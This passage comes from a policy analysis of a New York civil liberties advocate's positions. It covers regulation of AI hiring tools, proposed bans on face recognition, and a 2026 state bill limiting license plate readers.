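Two complaints are weak evidence that employers comply unless applicants know about the tools and can easily report violations. The comptroller found that applicants are often unaware that AI is screening them, according to a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DCWP also lets employers give notice on a general employment page without naming the position. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, which included better complaint routing, staff training and more proactive reviews.

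All this supports Schwarz's view that the law does little to hold employers accountable. In 2020 he predicted weak enforcement because the Commission on Human Rights lacked capacity. The Council made DCWP responsible for enforcement instead, and it was still weak. There is less evidence for his claim that the law fails to protect people from bias, since none of these studies measured whether hiring discrimination rose or fell after the law took effect.

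### The BOT Act and the industry's objections

In his September 2024 testimony, Schwarz favored the BOT Act as a replacement. The bill would require employers to post their impact assessments in a public registry, tell people about the tools, and offer alternative selection procedures, human review and appeals. It would also ban tools with a discriminatory impact and add protections against workplace surveillance, which Local Law 144 doesn't cover. An employer whose tool had an impact ratio of 0.6 might have to stop using it, depending on how the state judged discriminatory impact.

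The bill returned in the 2025–2026 session as S.185. It was still a proposal in May 2026, when *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026) recorded a union official's support for it. It will lapse at the end of 2026 unless it becomes law by then.

That support came at a State Senate hearing on January 15, 2026, about a broader bill, the New York AI Act. The act would require independent audits, notice and a right to appeal when AI is used in high-stakes decisions such as hiring. Neither Schwarz nor anyone else from the NYCLU testified on the six panels, including the two for advocates and community groups, though the organization may have sent written testimony. Several of the industry's objections would also apply to the BOT Act, because it too requires impartial assessments and public disclosure.

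Alex Spyropoulos of Tech:NYC, a technology trade group, said there were too few qualified auditors and no settled standards. He expected companies to feel pressure to hire auditors who gave favorable results. Schwarz had the same worry about vendors in 2020, but he wanted experts and stakeholders to design an independent process. Danny Manimbo of Schellman, an auditing firm, replied that accredited firms already certify companies under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. But the standard covers how a company manages AI and does not regulate what its systems produce, so a certificate would not tell an applicant whether a hiring tool was biased. Corinne Worthington of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, who supported the principles of the AI Act, agreed that no existing framework could reliably pass or fail an algorithm and wanted New York to write one.

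Alex Alonso of the Society for Human Resource Management cited Local Law 144 as a warning about unclear definitions, saying that some employers had done more than the law required while others had put off adopting tools. Alex Peña of the Partnership for New York City, a business group, feared that the AI Act would cover any tool that influenced a decision. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology considered its scope narrow, because a system generally had to be a substantial factor in an important decision. A more exact test would give employers more certainty, but they could arrange their hiring process to avoid it, as in Schwarz's example of two equally weighted tools.

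Industry witnesses said that the cost of repeated audits and reports would fall hardest on small businesses. Manimbo put the first year of an ISO 42001 audit at $20,000 to $50,000, which is modest for a large company but could be a lot for a small one that screens a few dozen applicants. Hall argued that small businesses would benefit from rules because they need to know that the products they buy are safe and won't put them in legal jeopardy. A vendor could spread the cost by paying for one audit that covers all its customers, but that audit might miss how each customer used the tool.

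Spyropoulos and Chris Gilrein of TechNet, another trade group, preferred to rely on existing discrimination law and fill specific gaps in it. Peña added in writing that well-designed AI could discriminate less than people do, since human bias often leaves no record. Hall and Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that people can't use their rights if they don't know that software evaluated them. The comptroller's findings support that reply. Rahnold Thomas of the NAACP's state conference argued that existing law doesn't cover systems that produce unequal results without intent. His argument is weaker, because a disparate impact claim doesn't require intent.

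Gonzalez and another witness, Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, cited a lawsuit brought under existing law against the software company Workday over its resume screening. The suit alleges age bias, which a Local Law 144 audit does not have to measure.

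## Face recognition and license plate readers

Schwarz wants lawmakers to ban face recognition in businesses, residential buildings and government, but he would let police keep using license plate readers under strict limits. Both technologies can record the movements of people who aren't suspected of anything. He argued against face recognition before the City Council in June 2024, and two years later he helped write a state bill on plate readers.

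### The case for a ban

The June 2024 hearing dealt with two bills. Intro. 217 would have stopped businesses open to the public from using biometric technology to identify customers, and required written consent before they collected any biometric data. Intro. 425 would have stopped landlords from using the technology to identify tenants and their guests. Schwarz supported both bills. He also asked the Council to ban biometric surveillance by police and other government agencies, which neither bill covered. (The NYCLU's web page for this testimony has no byline, but the document itself names him, so it belongs with his confirmed testimonies.)

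Schwarz called these tools "dangerous when they work as advertised but also when they don't". He argued that their failures hurt women and people of color most, because the software is less accurate for them. An ice rink turned away a Black teenager after a false match. The Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition after the software falsely identified customers as shoplifters. Such cases show that false matches harm people, but they can't establish how often errors happen or to whom.

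Schwarz cited two studies on faces to support that claim. One evaluated eleven commercial systems. The other, *Gender Shades*, tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photo, which is a different task from deciding whether two photos show the same person. A 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, provides stronger evidence. It found that many algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify people who were not white, according to Guerrero (2026) in *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition*.

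Madison Square Garden is his main example of harm from a system that works. The company that runs it used face recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing it, even if they had already bought tickets. *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026) reports that Radio City Music Hall turned away a mother chaperoning a Girl Scout troop because she worked for one of those firms. The system identified her correctly, and a more accurate one would exclude people like her more reliably, so better algorithms don't answer this objection.

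Schwarz also warned that hackers could steal biometric data and that people can't change their faces the way they can change a password. In June 2026 hackers broke into Madison Square Garden's systems. Guerrero reports that they published 45 gigabytes of data, including face recognition records and surveillance logs from up to 26 million visitors.

Tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers, an apartment complex in Brooklyn, campaigned successfully against their landlord's plan to install a face recognition entrance. Schwarz argued that the system would have tracked every resident's comings and goings, made it harder for some people to get into their own building, and led to dangerous encounters when it misidentified someone. Because the system never operated, the case is evidence of what landlords may want to install, but not of how often such systems go wrong.

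To support his call for a ban on police use of face recognition, Schwarz cited the record of the New York Police Department (NYPD). He pointed to a 2019 Georgetown Law report that officers had searched with photos of celebrity lookalikes, edited suspects' photos to get a match, and detained people almost entirely because of possible matches. He also cited press reports that dozens of officers had run more than 11,000 searches with Clearview AI, which uses photos scraped from social media, although the department had rejected the software. In August 2020 the police used an activist's Instagram photo to identify him in connection with a Black Lives Matter protest. Schwarz, who did not call that match a mistake, thought accurate face recognition would be just as worrying, given the department's past surveillance of political dissenters and Muslims.

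He wanted changes to both Council bills. Intro. 425 gave tenants no right to sue, and he expected little enforcement without one. Intro. 217 let people sue, but anyone whose data a business had collected without consent would first have to notify the business and give it 30 days to fix the violation. A business could therefore ignore the consent rule until someone caught it. He also wanted businesses to publish their data policies without waiting for a request.

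### Schools

New York State adopted a moratorium on biometric technology in schools in 2020, after the NYCLU sued over a face recognition system in Lockport. In *NY is Ignoring the Ban on Facial Recognition in Schools*, an article on the NYCLU's website, Miguel and Schwarz accused state officials of approving grants for the technology anyway. The article is undated, but it had appeared by June 2022, when Biometric Update covered its findings in *New York school districts plan facial recognition security despite ban*.

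Miguel and Schwarz found that a state review board had approved at least sixteen proposals in two years that included products from Avigilon, a camera company. One Avigilon program advertised face recognition against a watch list. Two more districts had won approval for cameras from Verkada, which switched its face search features off by default in Illinois and Texas but not in New York. The moratorium covered purchases as well as use, so a school could break it without turning the software on. The approvals don't prove that any school scanned a student's face.

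In September 2023, Education Commissioner Betty Rosa issued an order barring schools from buying or using face recognition until further notice (New York State Education Department, 2023). She cited possibly higher error rates for several groups, including children and people of color, and said there was little information on real cases in which the technology had helped prevent violence. The order counts a grant application as a purchase, so it bars the practice that Miguel and Schwarz had described. It lets local schools decide whether to use other biometric tools, whereas Miguel and Schwarz had argued that no school should use biometric surveillance on children. The 2020 law already required a state report before any decision, so the order is not evidence that their article changed the outcome.

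### What police, shops and landlords say

The NYPD's current policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), addresses several of Schwarz's complaints. Investigators compare a photo of an unknown person with arrest and parole photos, excluding those from sealed arrests. They may crop, rotate or brighten the photo but not materially alter it. An investigator, colleagues and a supervisor review the candidates the software suggests. A match is only a lead, so officers need other evidence to make an arrest. The department says it does not run face recognition in real time or use it to identify people in crowds or at political rallies, and that it has never arrested anyone solely because of a match.

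These limits matter if officers follow them, but the Clearview searches show that some officers ignored an earlier decision. Human review is also a weaker safeguard than it appears. The software picks people who resemble the person in the image, so a reviewer who sees a resemblance adds no independent evidence.

The department denies that the technology has had unequal effects on protected groups. It points to major improvements in accuracy that NIST has found, and says it uses only algorithms that NIST has evaluated. But an algorithm can perform poorly in an evaluation, and the policy gives no error rates from the department's own searches. Even with better software, groups that the police arrest more often would face more of the risk of a false match, because only people whose photos are in the collection can be falsely matched. Miguel and Schwarz made a similar point about databases of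 mugshots.

Shops defend face recognition as a cheap way to stop repeat thieves. The Manhattan Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber calls on NYC Council to regulate, not ban, biometric security tools* (2026) argued that a ban would hurt small businesses most, because they can't afford to hire off-duty police officers instead. The Chamber proposed requiring customers' consent and treating security uses differently from commercial ones. Those proposals are hard to combine, because a store has to scan everyone to find a known shoplifter, who is unlikely to agree to a scan.

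The Partnership for New York City, which represents large employers, objected in *New York City Council Committee on Technology Int. 213-2025* (2026) that the successor to Intro. 217 appeared to ban even voluntary uses, such as a faster stadium line for customers who sign up. This is a good objection, because Schwarz's complaints mostly concern people who have no choice or don't know they are being scanned. A narrow exception could allow such a service if the system scanned only people who had enrolled and everyone else could use an ordinary entrance.

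Avery (2026), speaking for landlords, argued in *The Real Estate Board of New York to The City Council* that biometric systems could protect tenants from known threats, such as an abuser under a protection order. He wanted tenants to decide whether to give their data. But a tenant's consent doesn't cover guests, and a camera can only detect a dangerous visitor by checking every visitor.

### The Council bills in 2026

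Neither bill passed before the Council's session ended in 2025. On January 29, 2026, Council Member Shahana Hanif reintroduced the business bill (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 213*, 2026), and Council Member Pierina Sanchez reintroduced the housing bill as Intro. 428. After the supermarket chain Wegmans put up signs about biometric data collection at its city stores, Schwarz again backed both bills in *New York Grocery Stores Are Scanning Your Face. Lawmakers Can Stop It*, an article he wrote with a colleague, Drath.

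In March, Levine (2026), the commissioner of the city's consumer protection department, took no position on Intro. 213, saying that his staff lacked expertise in the technology (*Testimony of Deputy Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). In August he endorsed the ban at a rally outside Madison Square Garden. By then 28 of the Council's 51 members had co-sponsored the bill, but Lane reported that Speaker Julie Menin had not endorsed it. The Council still had not passed it on November 13, when the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.) again called for a ban. Syracuse's Common Council voted unanimously in May for a ban covering most businesses, according to S.T.O.P. (2026).

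### What license plate readers record and share

An automatic license plate reader (ALPR) records every vehicle that passes, whereas a speed camera is supposed to record only drivers who break the limit. The reader stores at least the plate, date, time and place, and often the make, model, color, roof rack and stickers. In *How License Plate Readers Track Your Every Move*, Schwarz and Holmes argue that enough of these records can show where someone works and worships, which doctors they visit and which protests they attend.

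Flock Safety, the largest license plate reader network, has more than 80,000 cameras in the United States, and a police department that uses it can let agencies elsewhere search its records. Syracuse police did this "inadvertently", according to Schwarz and Holmes. Officers from across the country searched Syracuse drivers' data 4.4 million times between June 2024 and July 2025, and labeled 2,097 of those searches as immigration-related.

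That is about one search in 2,100. The label depends on the reason an officer enters, so the true number could be higher. A nationwide search would include Syracuse even if the officer had no interest in the city, and most of the 4.4 million searches may have been of that kind. Even so, outside agencies had access on a huge scale, and some used it for immigration cases after a local department had picked the wrong setting.

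### The 2026 state bill

New York has no minimum standards for how agencies collect, keep or use license plate data, as Hughes (2026) reported in November in *NYS lawmakers look to regulate Flock automated license plate readers*. The bill A.10808/S.9890 would set some. Central Current, a Syracuse news outlet, reports that Schwarz helped write it, and Schwarz and Holmes say the NYCLU drafted it with partners. Pam Hunter sponsors the bill in the Assembly, and Senator Hinchey introduced the Senate version in April 2026.

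Under the Senate text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), police could check plates against a list of wanted vehicles, or enter a particular vehicle by hand, to find one that

- belongs to someone with an outstanding felony arrest warrant;
- is unregistered or uninsured;
- contains a missing person or evidence of where that person is;
- is stolen;
- is being used in a felony or an escape from one.

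Agencies could also use readers for parking, tolls, entry to secured areas and traffic enforcement. Schwarz and Holmes describe the permitted police uses as including "felony investigations", but the text is narrower. A detective investigating a recent murder, with no warrant yet for a suspect, would have trouble justifying a search under the listed uses. Traffic enforcement is a broad category that could keep many cameras running.

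The bill would require agencies to delete plate data within 48 hours, with exceptions for evidence, court orders, requests from defense lawyers and unresolved fines or fees. They could share data freely only with other government bodies in New York. Federal agencies would need a judge's warrant or another valid federal court order. Other states would need a judge's warrant for a type of case on the bill's permitted list, involving an act that is a felony in New York. Schwarz and Holmes cite Texas police who used out-of-state plate data to look for a woman they believed had ended her own pregnancy. A Texas warrant in such a case would probably not meet the bill's requirements.

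Agencies would also have to keep a record of every search for three years, showing who made it, when and why, and how many plates it returned. A person harmed by a violation could sue for actual damages or $1,000, plus attorneys' fees. Schwarz had tried and failed to get a right to sue and attorneys' fees into the city's hiring law. But the bill would require agencies to redact plate numbers from the search records, so someone whose former partner is a police officer could see that the officer had made many searches but might not be able to prove that they were for her car.

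### How long to keep the data

Suppose a camera reads a car twice a day, on the way to and from work. The table shows how many of those reads the system holds at any one time if nobody flags the car.

| Retention limit | Where it applies | Stored reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | Westchester County police, as a minimum | About 1,460 |
| 30 days | Syracuse police; Flock's default | About 60 |
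| 48 hours | The New York bill | 4 |
| 3 minutes | New Hampshire | 1 just after each trip, otherwise 0 |

Sixty plate reads are enough to reveal a driver's routine and any break in it, while four show where the car was yesterday and today. Schwarz called New Hampshire's three-minute limit on keeping reads the "golden standard" because it gives police time to check a plate but leaves almost no history to search. Hunter told Central Current that three minutes was enough for officers there.

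Schwarz told Central Current that deleting data quickly enough removes the harm. This overstates the protection, because an agency could still search the previous day's plate reads or follow a car through live alerts. Drivers would also depend on the limits on use and sharing.

The Westchester figures come from a class-action lawsuit against the county's police over their plate readers. The NYCLU brought it with the Knight First Amendment Institute, New York University's Policing Project and the law firm Freshfields. Schwarz is not among the lawyers listed. The groups argue that the system violates the state constitution's protection against unreasonable searches and exceeds the department's legal authority. They say at least 575 cameras made more than 264 million recordings in 2024, over 99% of them unrelated to any suspected crime. They also say more than 50 outside agencies have access,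 including Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). At that rate, two years of data comes to about 528 million recordings, compared with about 1.4 million under a 48-hour limit.

### Between the police and the Electronic Frontier Foundation

Schwarz told Central Current that the bill "strikes a balance" between legitimate police uses and the tracking of millions of drivers. Police see value in data that the bill would deny them. *Eyes on the Road* (Vesey, 2026) reports that the police chief of Hempstead Village, on Long Island, said arrests for stolen vehicles had tripled. It also reports that vehicle thefts in Nassau County fell from about 1,100 in 2022 to 651 in 2025, though other causes may have contributed.

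Those results support using the cameras more than they support keeping the data for a month. The bill would still let readers flag stolen cars as they pass. Long retention helps most when police learn about a crime late. If a family returns from a two-week vacation to find their house burgled, a 48-hour limit would already have erased any record of the burglar's car. Under the bill, police would lose some cases like this. At a state Assembly hearing in November 2026, Schwarz rejected keeping data in case it proves useful, calling it "precisely the logic of mass surveillance" (Campbell, 2026, *NY civil liberties groups push for 48-hour limit*). His objection is one of principle and doesn't show that few cases would be lost.

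The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects instead that regulation does not go far enough. EFF (2026) holds that the mass collection of drivers' locations "should not exist", and that no policy can make these systems safe, because tracking everyone is itself the harm. But it also urges states to require warrants and set deletion deadlines while the systems remain. It could therefore support rules like those in Schwarz's bill without agreeing that they strike the right balance.

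EFF's argument closely resembles Schwarz's argument that accurate face recognition would still be dangerous. He has a practical reason to treat the technologies differently, because police can check a plate against a list and then delete it, and a driver can replace a plate but not a face. This distinction is less convincing for police investigations, where the NYPD says its policy is to use face recognition to search for one unknown person at a time, while a plate reader records everyone who drives past. His stricter position on police face recognition therefore depends heavily on the technology's errors and the department's record of misusing it.

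The plate reader bill, A.10808/S.9890, has not passed. Lawmakers were still considering restrictions on November 10, 2026 (Wooten, 2026, *NY lawmakers weigh new restrictions on license plate reader cameras amid concerns*). Central Current reports that they won't formally take up the bill until January 2027. The bill will lapse with the current session at the end of 2026, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
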